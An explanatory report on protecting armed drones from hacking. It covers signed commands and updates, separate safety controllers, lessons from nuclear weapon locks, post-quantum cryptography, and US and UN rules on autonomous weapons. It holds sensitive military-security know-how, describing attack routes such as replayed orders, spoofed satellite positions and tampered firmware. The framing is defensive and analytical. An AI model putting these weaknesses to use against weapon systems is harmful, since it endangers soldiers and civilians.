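Command authentication stops strangers from giving a drone orders. The drone and its ground station share a secret key, a long random number. The ground station uses the key to calculate a short code from each order and sends both to the drone. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. Each order also contains a number that goes up every time, so the drone can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and replayed.

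If every drone has its own key, an enemy who extracts the key from a captured drone can't command any others. The Unitree robots all had the same built-in keys, so keys extracted from one would work on the rest. Authentication prevents an enemy from misdirecting or co-opting a drone by radio, but it doesn't prevent jamming, and the drone must also encrypt its video to prevent spying. Authentication codes add only a few bytes to each message. Protecting the keys is harder, since a laptop that commands 500 drones needs access to 500 keys. A separate chip can hold the keys and calculate the codes without releasing a key. An attacker on the laptop could still misuse the chip, but only while they had access to it.

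Signed updates protect the drone when the crew install new software, but an attacker might change the software afterwards. A checked start-up catches such changes the next time the drone is switched on. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until everything is running. If a check fails, the drone won't start, so the attacker disables it instead of taking control of it. The drone should also refuse old versions of its software, which may contain known flaws even though their signatures are genuine.

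Signature checks don't stop an exploit that works in flight, after the checks have finished. They also inconvenience crews who modify their own drones, because every change needs a signature.

Maps and target lists need signatures too, preferably two. One officer plans the mission and signs the file, then another reviews it on a separate system and signs it too. The drone must check both signatures itself, because an attacker who controlled the planning server could make the server skip the check.

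Requiring approval from two officers on separate computers prevents misdirection and co-option only as far as the two systems are really separate. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each computer. If the two chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.04% chance (0.02 × 0.02) of controlling both. But if both computers get their maps from the same server, one attack on the server could deceive both officers. The second review also takes time, and if it lasts 30 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved about 330 metres. Two approvals are therefore easier to require for a mission file than for each shot at a moving target.

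A one-way data link is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no software can make it carry data backwards. A hacker in an intelligence centre can't use the link that brings in a drone's video to reach the drone. When reports enter a planning system through a one-way link, a malicious program inside can't use the link to send secrets out, though a malicious file can still come in. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. A link that only carries video out also can't carry a recall order if the crew need to stop a hacked weapon. One-way links therefore suit depots and planning rooms better than most drones.

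### Taking the trigger away from the mission computer

In a simple design, the safe-and-arm device waits until the drone has launched and flown a minimum distance, and then the mission computer determines when the warhead detonates. An attacker who controls that computer only has to let the drone take off normally.

A safer design puts a physical switch in the firing circuit that only a small, separate safety controller can close. The mission computer can request a detonation but can't cause one alone. The controller has its own clock and position sensors, but no camera or radio. Before launch, the crew use a cable to load limits that two officers have signed. The controller keeps the circuit closed only while the drone stays within those limits. If the controller crashes or loses power, a spring opens the circuit.

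A time limit is probably the most reliable, because the controller's clock doesn't depend on a radio signal. It also limits distance. A drone that flies at up to 20 metres per second and can attack only in its first 15 minutes can't hit anything more than 18 kilometres away in still air, even if someone sends it false satellite signals. A map boundary is more precise, but those signals can defeat it more easily. The controller can reduce this risk by comparing the satellite position with its motion sensors and opening the circuit if they disagree.

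A limit on the number of attacks matters most for reusable weapons. In the earlier example, 50 compromised drones could fire all 200 missiles within half an hour. If the controllers allowed only one shot per human authorisation, the drones could fire at most 50 missiles, even if nobody noticed the problem. A single-use drone can attack only once, so an army would instead have to limit how many drones one authorisation can launch.

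These limits reduce the harm from misdirection and co-option, but a compromised weapon could still attack an ambulance inside the permitted area. They also prevent the army from attacking some valid targets, such as a tank 100 metres outside the boundary.

The drone also needs a defined safe state for when it loses contact. One option is to let its permission to attack expire. For example, the ground station could send an authenticated renewal every minute, and the safety controller could allow attacks only for ten minutes after the time stamped on the latest one. The mission computer would pass these messages to the controller but couldn't forge them, and the time stamps would prevent it from using old ones later. If the crew suspected a compromise, they would stop sending renewals. This is more reliable than sending an order to stop, which an attacker could block, because blocking renewals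 only disarms the drone.

The ten-minute limit is a trade-off. The drone can keep its permission through five minutes of jamming, but a compromised drone could keep attacking for up to ten minutes after the crew noticed. An enemy who jams for longer could disarm every drone in the area, so an army under heavy jamming may want a much longer limit, or no limit.

Flying home isn't always safe either, because an enemy might divert the drone with false satellite signals, as Iran claims to have done with the Sentinel. The drone should disconnect its firing circuit before it returns or lands.

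### How nuclear weapons handle the problem

American nuclear weapons have locks to protect against unauthorized use and separate safety devices to protect against accidents.

The locks, called permissive action links, came into use in the early 1960s, after inspectors found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. A modern lock prevents arming until it receives the correct codes. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, it needs two codes, entered at the same time or close together, so that nobody can arm the weapon alone.

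Early electromechanical locks had four-digit codes, while later ones had codes of up to 12 digits and limited the number of attempts. With ten guesses, an intruder would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding a 12-digit one. To stop intruders from bypassing the lock, designers buried it deep inside the weapon and made some weapons disable themselves if anyone tampered with them.

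Relying on flight conditions to arm a weapon is risky because an accident can reproduce them. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) observe in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that accidents often resemble the way a weapon is meant to be delivered. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. The breakup and fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, according to an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons. A single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. A drone launched normally on an altered mission would also meet the expected flight conditions, so checking them would not reveal the change.

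Sandia surrounded the detonation circuit with a barrier and controlled the way through it with strong links, rugged mechanical switches that work only after receiving a particular pattern of signals. The pattern is often 24 signals long, with two possible types of signal, so a random sequence would have a roughly 1 in 17 million (2^24) chance of being correct. A wrong signal usually locks the switch.

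Since a severe enough fire can destroy any barrier, the weapon also has weak links, which are parts it needs to detonate but that fail early. A common example is a capacitor that melts before the strong link gives way. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares this to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to fail long before the steel around it.

In 1968, American officials set a limit for accidental nuclear detonations of 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and 1 in a million per accident. Wolfgang explains that proving a single device meets the accident limit could require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever build. Designers therefore put two independent devices in series, each with a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, so the chance of both failing is at most 1 in a million. One usually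 responds to a signal of human intent and the other to the conditions of flight. They use different mechanisms so that a single cause is less likely to defeat both.

The most useful idea for drones is to store the intent signal's pattern outside the weapon system. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) recommends this, for example using a card or plug-in key that the operator inserts only when the weapon is needed. The wiring and computers in between can then behave unpredictably in a crash without much danger, because none of them contains the pattern.

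However, Mueller and colleagues were guarding against accidents and careless handling, and they say they were not trying to stop a determined adversary. The pattern usually isn't secret. A hacker could record it on its way to the weapon and use it again, so a drone needs a secret code that changes each time, which the authenticated renewals described above would provide.

### Never and always

A nuclear weapon must never detonate without a valid order and must always work when given one. These aims conflict because each extra lock could fail or delay a launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and gave priority to readiness.

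The armed forces resisted the locks for years, partly for political reasons. A participant in *When your security is too secure*, a mailing-list discussion from 2025, writes that senior generals disliked President Kennedy and took the order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them. The military eventually accepted the locks, partly because they let commanders spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control over their use. Even so, in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no such locks.

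According to a well-known story, the Air Force set the launch code at its missile silos to 00000000 so that entering it wouldn't delay a launch. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses permissive action links with use control systems, which control the launch rather than the arming of the warhead. If the code was all zeros, the lock was useless for the same reason as the default passwords GAO found on newer weapons.

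The Navy did not use the locks at sea, partly because messages don't always reach submarines. It relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. An autonomous drone also has to work out of contact, but it has no crew on board to serve as a substitute for the lock.

### What carries over to cheap drones

A cheap drone can use the principle of a strong link, but its part can't be built the same way. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes workers assembling the tiny pieces of strong links by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. One factory had just built its 1,000th strong link for a single type of warhead. An army that buys 100,000 drones for a few hundred dollars each needs a part that a machine can assemble.

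Size may be less of a problem. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood described experimental motors for strong links that were 8 millimetres across and 3 millimetres thick. But they noted that some older warheads had no room for a strong link, so a drone's designers should leave space for one from the start.

Large production runs make testing easier. The maker of 100,000 drones can test 3,000 safe-and-arm devices. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5%, so a perfect result would be good evidence that the rate is lower. Such tests can show that accidental failures are rare, but they don't measure the risk from hackers, who look for the one input that always defeats the device.

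A lock is also less useful on a stolen drone than on a stolen nuclear weapon, because a thief can remove the drone's lock and attach a home-made bomb but can't easily replace a nuclear warhead. A drone's lock is mainly useful against someone who attacks many drones from a distance.

A mistake that makes a weapon fail is easier to accept in a cheap drone than in a nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon that has permanently disabled itself must go back to the factory, while a crew can throw away a drone and launch another. Designers can therefore make the drone disarm itself whenever something looks wrong, provided an enemy can't trigger this across the whole fleet.

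A limit on wrong guesses would be a mistake here. If a drone locked itself after ten wrong codes, an enemy could disable a fleet by broadcasting ten wrong codes to it. A 128-bit key has too many possible values to guess, so the drone can ignore wrong codes.

The other big difference is how often people use the weapons. Nuclear crews practise for an order that may never come, while a drone crew may launch dozens of attacks in a day. If each approval takes ten minutes, drone crews will probably find ways around the procedure.

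### Cryptography that ages faster than the weapon

Signatures and authentication codes depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This is a risk for weapons that stay in service for decades. If someone finds a quick solution to the problem behind a drone's signature scheme, they could calculate the manufacturer's secret key from the public key stored in every drone, then sign malicious firmware without breaking into the manufacturer.

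On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had each discovered weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet. These weaknesses have always existed, because they come from the mathematics itself. The companies reported them to the American government and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

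The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on any weapon. But the companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, and a hostile government that found the same weaknesses would probably keep them secret. Both companies plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

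The replacements are called post-quantum algorithms because they are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break many current schemes if engineers build large enough ones. They rest on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the American government's standard versions. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new American national security systems must use such algorithms from January 1, 2027. The government has also moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The new deadline is ambitious. According to *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, from Tom's Hardware, the National Security Agency (NSA) has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems.

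Checked start-up makes the change to post-quantum cryptography harder. The first program and its public key are in permanent memory so that an attacker can't replace them, but the owner can't replace them either. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, relays the NSA's warning that such parts may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware. For missiles, that could mean opening every one in storage.

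DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. An enemy could record a drone's encrypted video today and read it years later, even if the army has replaced the drone by then. A forged signature, by contrast, is dangerous only while some drone still trusts the old key, so the army can prevent this harm by replacing the key in time.

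The new algorithms might not last either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. In November, Anthropic shared a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the American government's main post-quantum standards. The companies say this attack is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. CIRG, a group that reviews such findings, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. That is completely impractical, but CIRG expects improvements. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and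 making each scheme easy to replace.

A weapon could follow this advice by requiring two signatures of unrelated types on every update, so that an attacker must break both schemes. It could also carry a spare key for a third scheme. But an attacker might tell the weapon to switch back to a weaker scheme, so it should allow changes only to newer schemes, and only through a cable.

Post-quantum signatures are also long. A common older type of signature takes up 64 bytes, while the strongest version of ML-DSA, the new American standard, takes up 4,627. Over a slow radio link that carries 9,600 bits per second, the older type would take about 0.05 seconds to send and the new one 3.9 seconds. The extra length hardly matters for a map that the crew load by cable, but it would delay an urgent order to stop. A shared secret key avoids the problem, since its codes can be as short as 16 bytes and don't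 depend on the mathematics of public keys. It is probably sensible to use shared keys for radio orders and post-quantum signatures for files.

Ageing matters little for a drone that an army builds and flies within a few months, but much more for drones stockpiled for a future war.

### The barriers on the imagined drone

The table applies these measures to the imagined drone. Most of the remaining risks involve an authorized person or computer, or a wrong target within the permitted limits.

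| Attack | Main barrier | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends a false order by radio | Command authentication with a separate key for each drone | An attacker who controls the ground station can send valid orders |
| A hacker alters firmware on the update server | Signed updates and checked start-up | The manufacturer may sign software that a hacker has already corrupted |
| A hacker changes the target list | Signatures from two officers on separate systems | The same false intelligence may deceive both officers |
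| An exploit takes over the mission computer in flight | Safety controller and a separate break in the firing circuit | The drone may attack the wrong target within its limits |
| Paint makes a lorry look like a tank | Limits on time, area and number of attacks | The drone may still destroy that lorry |
| An enemy jams the radio | Permission to attack expires and the firing circuit opens | The mission fails |
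| An enemy records the drone's video | Post-quantum encryption | Someone may break the encryption later |
| An enemy captures a drone | Separate keys | The enemy can study the recognition software |

### Weight, delay and new faults

One objection is that all these safeguards would make a drone a worse weapon. A safety controller and its wiring might weigh 50 grams, a tenth of the load a drone with a 500-gram capacity can carry. An army may feel unable to adopt such limits if its enemy doesn't.

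Safeguards can also block legitimate attacks. Suppose a drone has five safeguards, and each wrongly blocks 1% of attacks. If these failures are independent, a legitimate attack has a 0.99^5, or about 95%, chance of getting past all five. In a fleet of 1,000 drones each flying one mission, the safeguards would wrongly stop about 49 missions. If every safety controller has the same clock error, the failures could instead happen together, and the whole fleet might fail to arm on the same day, much as the F-22s' computers all shut down at the date line. Buying controllers of different designs would reduce that risk but cost more.

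Separate keys and signed files add almost no weight, so there seems to be little reason for any armed drone to go without them. A separate safety controller is harder to justify on a small drone that a pilot steers through a cable for ten minutes. It makes much more sense on a drone that carries several missiles and patrols for hours, where a compromise could do far more damage and an extra 50 grams would hardly matter.

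Armies may accept the remaining safeguards if they also have a military use, as the nuclear locks did. For example, commanders might accept limits on autonomous drones if the limits let them use the drones close to their own troops.

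## What do the rules on weapons require?

The rules on autonomous weapons mention hacking, but mostly require "appropriate" protection and leave officials and designers to decide what that means. The most detailed public rules are American, but a drone's designers could follow them and still leave out most of the specific safeguards that would limit the damage from a hack. International rules are vaguer, and in November 2026 a UN conference put off any decision on making them binding.

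### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to protect weapons against cyberattacks and tampering. The protection must suit the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A drone that carries several missiles therefore needs more protection than one with a small explosive charge.

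The directive lists "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of failure, so it covers a corrupted update as well as a false radio order. But designers only have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not to the lowest possible level, which would mean never attacking anything.

Some provisions resemble particular safeguards. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. It must go through repeated cyber tests, however the department buys it. Before it enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour, which should help with patches.

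Much of the detail is in other documents, such as Military Standard 882E, on system safety. The standard puts software in its strictest category if it controls dangerous hardware and nobody can intervene in time. If such software could cause a death, developers must analyse the code itself. They can do this with an open-source library, but a company that sells closed software may not let them see its code. For some of its cybersecurity rules, the directive relies on the manual for a process of setting weapon requirements. The Pentagon ordered an end to that process in August 2025.

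The directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", meaning cyber weapons such as a self-spreading program like Stuxnet, but an armed drone still has to meet the cybersecurity rules. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably matters more for the email route. An update server isn't a weapon, so its protection depends on the department's general rules for computers.

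### Who has to approve a weapon?

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before full development starts, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check the cybersecurity, the test plans or results, and a legal review. The deputy defense secretary can waive this approval if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing rules.

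Some weapons don't need it, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive doesn't apply at all to munitions a person guides manually, such as wire-guided ones, so a fibre-optic drone a pilot steers all the way to its target may fall outside it.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of an officer who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether searching for each one would make the drones autonomous weapons.

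According to the article, some weapons can also run fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous by policy alone. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator must still approve each attack. This distinction is reasonable in law but offers little protection against hacking, because the exemption from senior review depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. If a software setting is all that makes the drone wait for approval, an attacker who changes that setting has created an autonomous weapon that no senior official reviewed.

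The directive is also only department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and few waivers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill in Congress would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

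The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. No army could guarantee this if the rule is taken literally, but it does discourage designs that let a supplier switch off a weapon's AI remotely, since a hacker who breaks into the supplier may be able to do the same. Suppliers can still send patches with the government's knowledge and approval.

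### Getting security into the contract

A contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. In 2021, GAO found that only one of the four services it reviewed, the Air Force, had service-wide guidance on putting cybersecurity into weapons contracts. A good contract states the requirement, the grounds for rejecting the product, and how the government will check that the requirement is met.

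A clause requiring only that the imagined drone "shall be secure" would be nearly useless. A better clause would require the drone to refuse any update without a valid signature. Government testers would then try to load 1,000 altered updates, and the army could reject the whole delivery if a single drone accepted any of them.

The Navy revised its purchasing rules in 2022 to stress cybersecurity in design, but GAO found that the revision didn't address contracts. A senior defense official told GAO that standardising cybersecurity requirements is difficult.

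Other contract rules protect information on the contractor's computers but don't set standards for the weapon. Companies that handle sensitive defence information must follow a list of security practices and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In November 2025, the Pentagon began phasing in a certification scheme, CMMC, to check that they do. These rules address the malicious email more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but they exempt contracts that are solely for ordinary commercial products, which could include some of the parts in a cheap drone.

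The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to deal with known vulnerabilities and provide security updates, with the main duties due to apply from December 2027. It exempts products made exclusively for defence, so a printer may soon face more specific security rules than a weapon. A weapon maker that buys an ordinary camera module or router could still benefit from the updates, but only if it installs them.

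### Buying drones in a hurry

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. He also let colonels and Navy captains buy them. That December, the Pentagon set out a $1 billion plan to buy cheap attack drones, with 30,000 in the first phase at about $5,000 each and 150,000 later at about $2,300 each.

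The push has continued in 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, reporting directly to the department's leadership. At the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have the command working by October 1, 2027. The command's approved mission is to help "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement doesn't mention security, though a one-sentence mission leaves out much of what a command has to do.

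Militaries have good reason to approve and buy weapons quickly. A drone that takes five years to approve may be obsolete before anyone flies it, and slow purchasing also delays security fixes.

The directive's testing rules still apply despite the purchasing push, even to fast programmes. American law also bars the Pentagon from buying drones with certain parts, including flight-control boards, radios, cameras and operating software, from China and a few other countries. The Pentagon's list of approved drones, Blue UAS, is based on checks of their parts and cybersecurity.

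A ban on Chinese parts reduces the risk that a hostile government has planted a flaw or can order a supplier to plant one. It does little about accidental flaws. The URGENT/11 flaws, for example, were in an American company's operating system.

Repeated testing can add a lot to the price of a cheap drone. Suppose a thorough test by hired attackers costs $500,000. For an order of 10,000 identical drones, one test adds $50 to the price of each, or about 2% of a $2,300 price. But if the maker changes the software every month and the army repeats the full test each time, a year of testing costs $6 million, or $600 per drone. Managers under pressure to cut prices will be tempted to test only the first version. It would be cheaper to test each change against a short list of essential protections and run a full test once or twice a year.

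### Fourteen years of talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One lists safeguards that states should consider when developing or buying new weapons, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". Another recommends assessing and reducing risks during design, testing and use.

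The principles aren't binding. A state could consider cybersecurity, decide that it costs too much, and still comply with the wording. But the principles do show that governments with very different views of autonomous weapons all recognize hacking as a risk.

A group of government experts has since tried to agree on the contents of a possible treaty or other instrument. In 2023 it agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the area, duration and scale of its operation. These limits would also reduce the harm from a compromised weapon, if an attacker can't remove them.

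The experts, known as the GGE on LAWS, then spent three years on a more detailed draft. Their *Rolling text* (2025) is the December 2025 version, and the group's chair issued another in June. The chair told a United Nations committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

That agreement left large disputes unresolved. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, wanted additions so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. For example, it wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian building that soldiers have used may have returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Such a rule would also make a suspicious target list easier to spot, because the list should never include a house or an ordinary lorry.

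Another dispute was about whether one part of the draft should become legally binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted it to, and in *Box IV* (2026) objected to wording that presented that part as additional to states' legal obligations.

Support for negotiations grew from more than 40 states at the start of the March session (Varella, 2026) to more than 70 by August (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

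The review conference ended on November 21. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

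### Legal review of new weapons

One binding international rule already applies to all new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but its policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 repeats that requirement for autonomous weapons.

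Article 36 doesn't mention hacking. Reviewers normally consider how the state expects to use the weapon, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary explains that they need not foresee every possible misuse. A government could argue that an enemy's takeover of the weapon is a misuse and leave it out of the review.

The argument is weak if the government already knows about the danger. Suppose tests show that an enemy could probably redirect half the drones in any raid. International law prohibits weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military target, and these drones would arguably fall under that ban. If the tests instead suggest a 1% risk of a takeover, the weapon itself is probably lawful. A commander would still have to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which might mean grounding a fleet after a warning that someone has compromised it.

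Software updates also complicate weapons reviews. A missile's design may stay the same for years, but a drone could receive new recognition software every week. Reviewing every small patch would be impractical, but a single review at the start would miss a later change that made the drone much worse at recognising ambulances. The American directive requires a new senior review when changes to the algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take a weapon substantially outside its earlier approval. This test is sensible, but it only works if officials notice the change and agree that it is substantial.

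States don't have to publish their weapons reviews, and only a minority are known to have a formal procedure for conducting them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the reviewers asked about hacking.

### Would the rules have protected the imagined drone?

Suppose the American military buys the imagined drone, which is built mostly from commercial parts, and uses it to find and attack enemy vehicles. Directive 3000.09 would require testing, a legal review and senior approval. The table shows how a maker might still leave gaps if the testers and reviewers accepted them.

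| Measure | What the 2023 directive requires | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for each drone | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | Every drone has the same key |
| Signed updates | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | The laptop checks the signature, but the drone doesn't |
| Limits on time and area | The drone must stop or ask an operator if it can't stay within them | The mission computer enforces the limits, so an attacker can remove them |
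| Protected target lists | Suitable controls and human judgment over the use of force | One officer can change the list alone |
| Fast patching | The developers can reprogram the drone quickly | The army takes months to test each patch |

Good testers would probably object to the shared key, and they might well object to the others. The directive's main strength is that it requires someone to look for such problems. Its flexibility is also useful, since a small drone can't carry every safeguard. But the result depends on skilled testers, enough time and officials willing to delay a purchase, all of which are scarce when the department wants tens of thousands of drones quickly.

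A short list of minimum requirements would leave less to chance. The list could start with separate keys and signed updates. The army could still decide on heavier safeguards case by case.

If another country bought the same drone, the outcome would depend on that country's policies. Article 36 would require a legal review if the country were a party to the protocol, but neither it nor the 2019 principles would require any of the measures in the table. An armed group that built the drone from hobby parts would face no purchasing rules.

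### Prohibition, standards or existing law?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons rely mainly on arguments other than hacking, such as the loss of human control over killing. Hacking adds to their case because no test can show that a complicated weapon has no exploitable flaws. If armies never deploy large autonomous fleets, an attacker can't turn thousands of weapons on a town by changing one file. Many states that want a treaty favour banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest.

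However, a ban on autonomy would leave remotely piloted weapons with the same flawed processors and libraries, and a software update might be enough to make them autonomous. Security rules would therefore be needed even with a ban. A ban would still reduce the worst danger, because an attacker would find it harder to add working target recognition to a piloted drone than to change a list on an autonomous one.

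Supporters of technical standards would use them to deal with the flaws directly. Standards can cover both piloted and autonomous weapons, and officials can revise them as attacks change. Speed matters because an AI model can turn a published fix into an exploit within two days, while diplomats have spent 14 years discussing autonomous weapons. The United States has preferred national policies and voluntary commitments, including a 2023 declaration on military AI that calls for security testing throughout a system's life. Critics reply that a government can drop a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient.

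Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient because armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions in attack, whatever technology they use. A new treaty might bind careful states while others ignored it, and a detailed one could soon be out of date. These are reasonable objections to writing encryption methods into a treaty. But the existing duties are too general to help an engineer decide whether a drone should accept an unsigned map, so anyone who relies on them still needs technical standards.

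If hacking is the only concern, the case for standards is the strongest, because armies would need them even under a ban. A treaty could also include standards. For example, it could require every armed drone to authenticate its orders, but let engineers choose and update the method.

### Checking code that nobody may see

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun barrel, but they can't see from the outside whether a drone waits for human approval. Two drones that look identical might differ by one software setting, and their owner could change that setting the day after an inspection.

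The owner also has good reasons to keep the code secret, since a rival's inspectors could search it for vulnerabilities, and a more thorough inspection would be more useful to them.

A digital fingerprint could help a little. This is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different number. A state could give a neutral body the fingerprint of its approved software without revealing the code. After a suspicious attack, the state could show the code to trusted investigators, who would recalculate the fingerprint to check that the code hadn't been changed since.

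A matching fingerprint wouldn't prove that the drone had been running the approved code, because a hacked drone could report that code's fingerprint while running something else. Investigators would need the drone's memory, which the explosion may have destroyed, or records from a separate device that the attacker couldn't alter. They would also need to trust the state that handed over the evidence.

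Security rules should be easier to enforce than limits on autonomy in one respect. An army may gain an advantage by secretly making its weapons more autonomous, but it gains little by making them easy to hack, since hacked weapons might attack its own troops. It has less incentive to secure them if the likely victims are foreign civilians, or if commanders think the drones will be used up before an enemy learns how to attack them.
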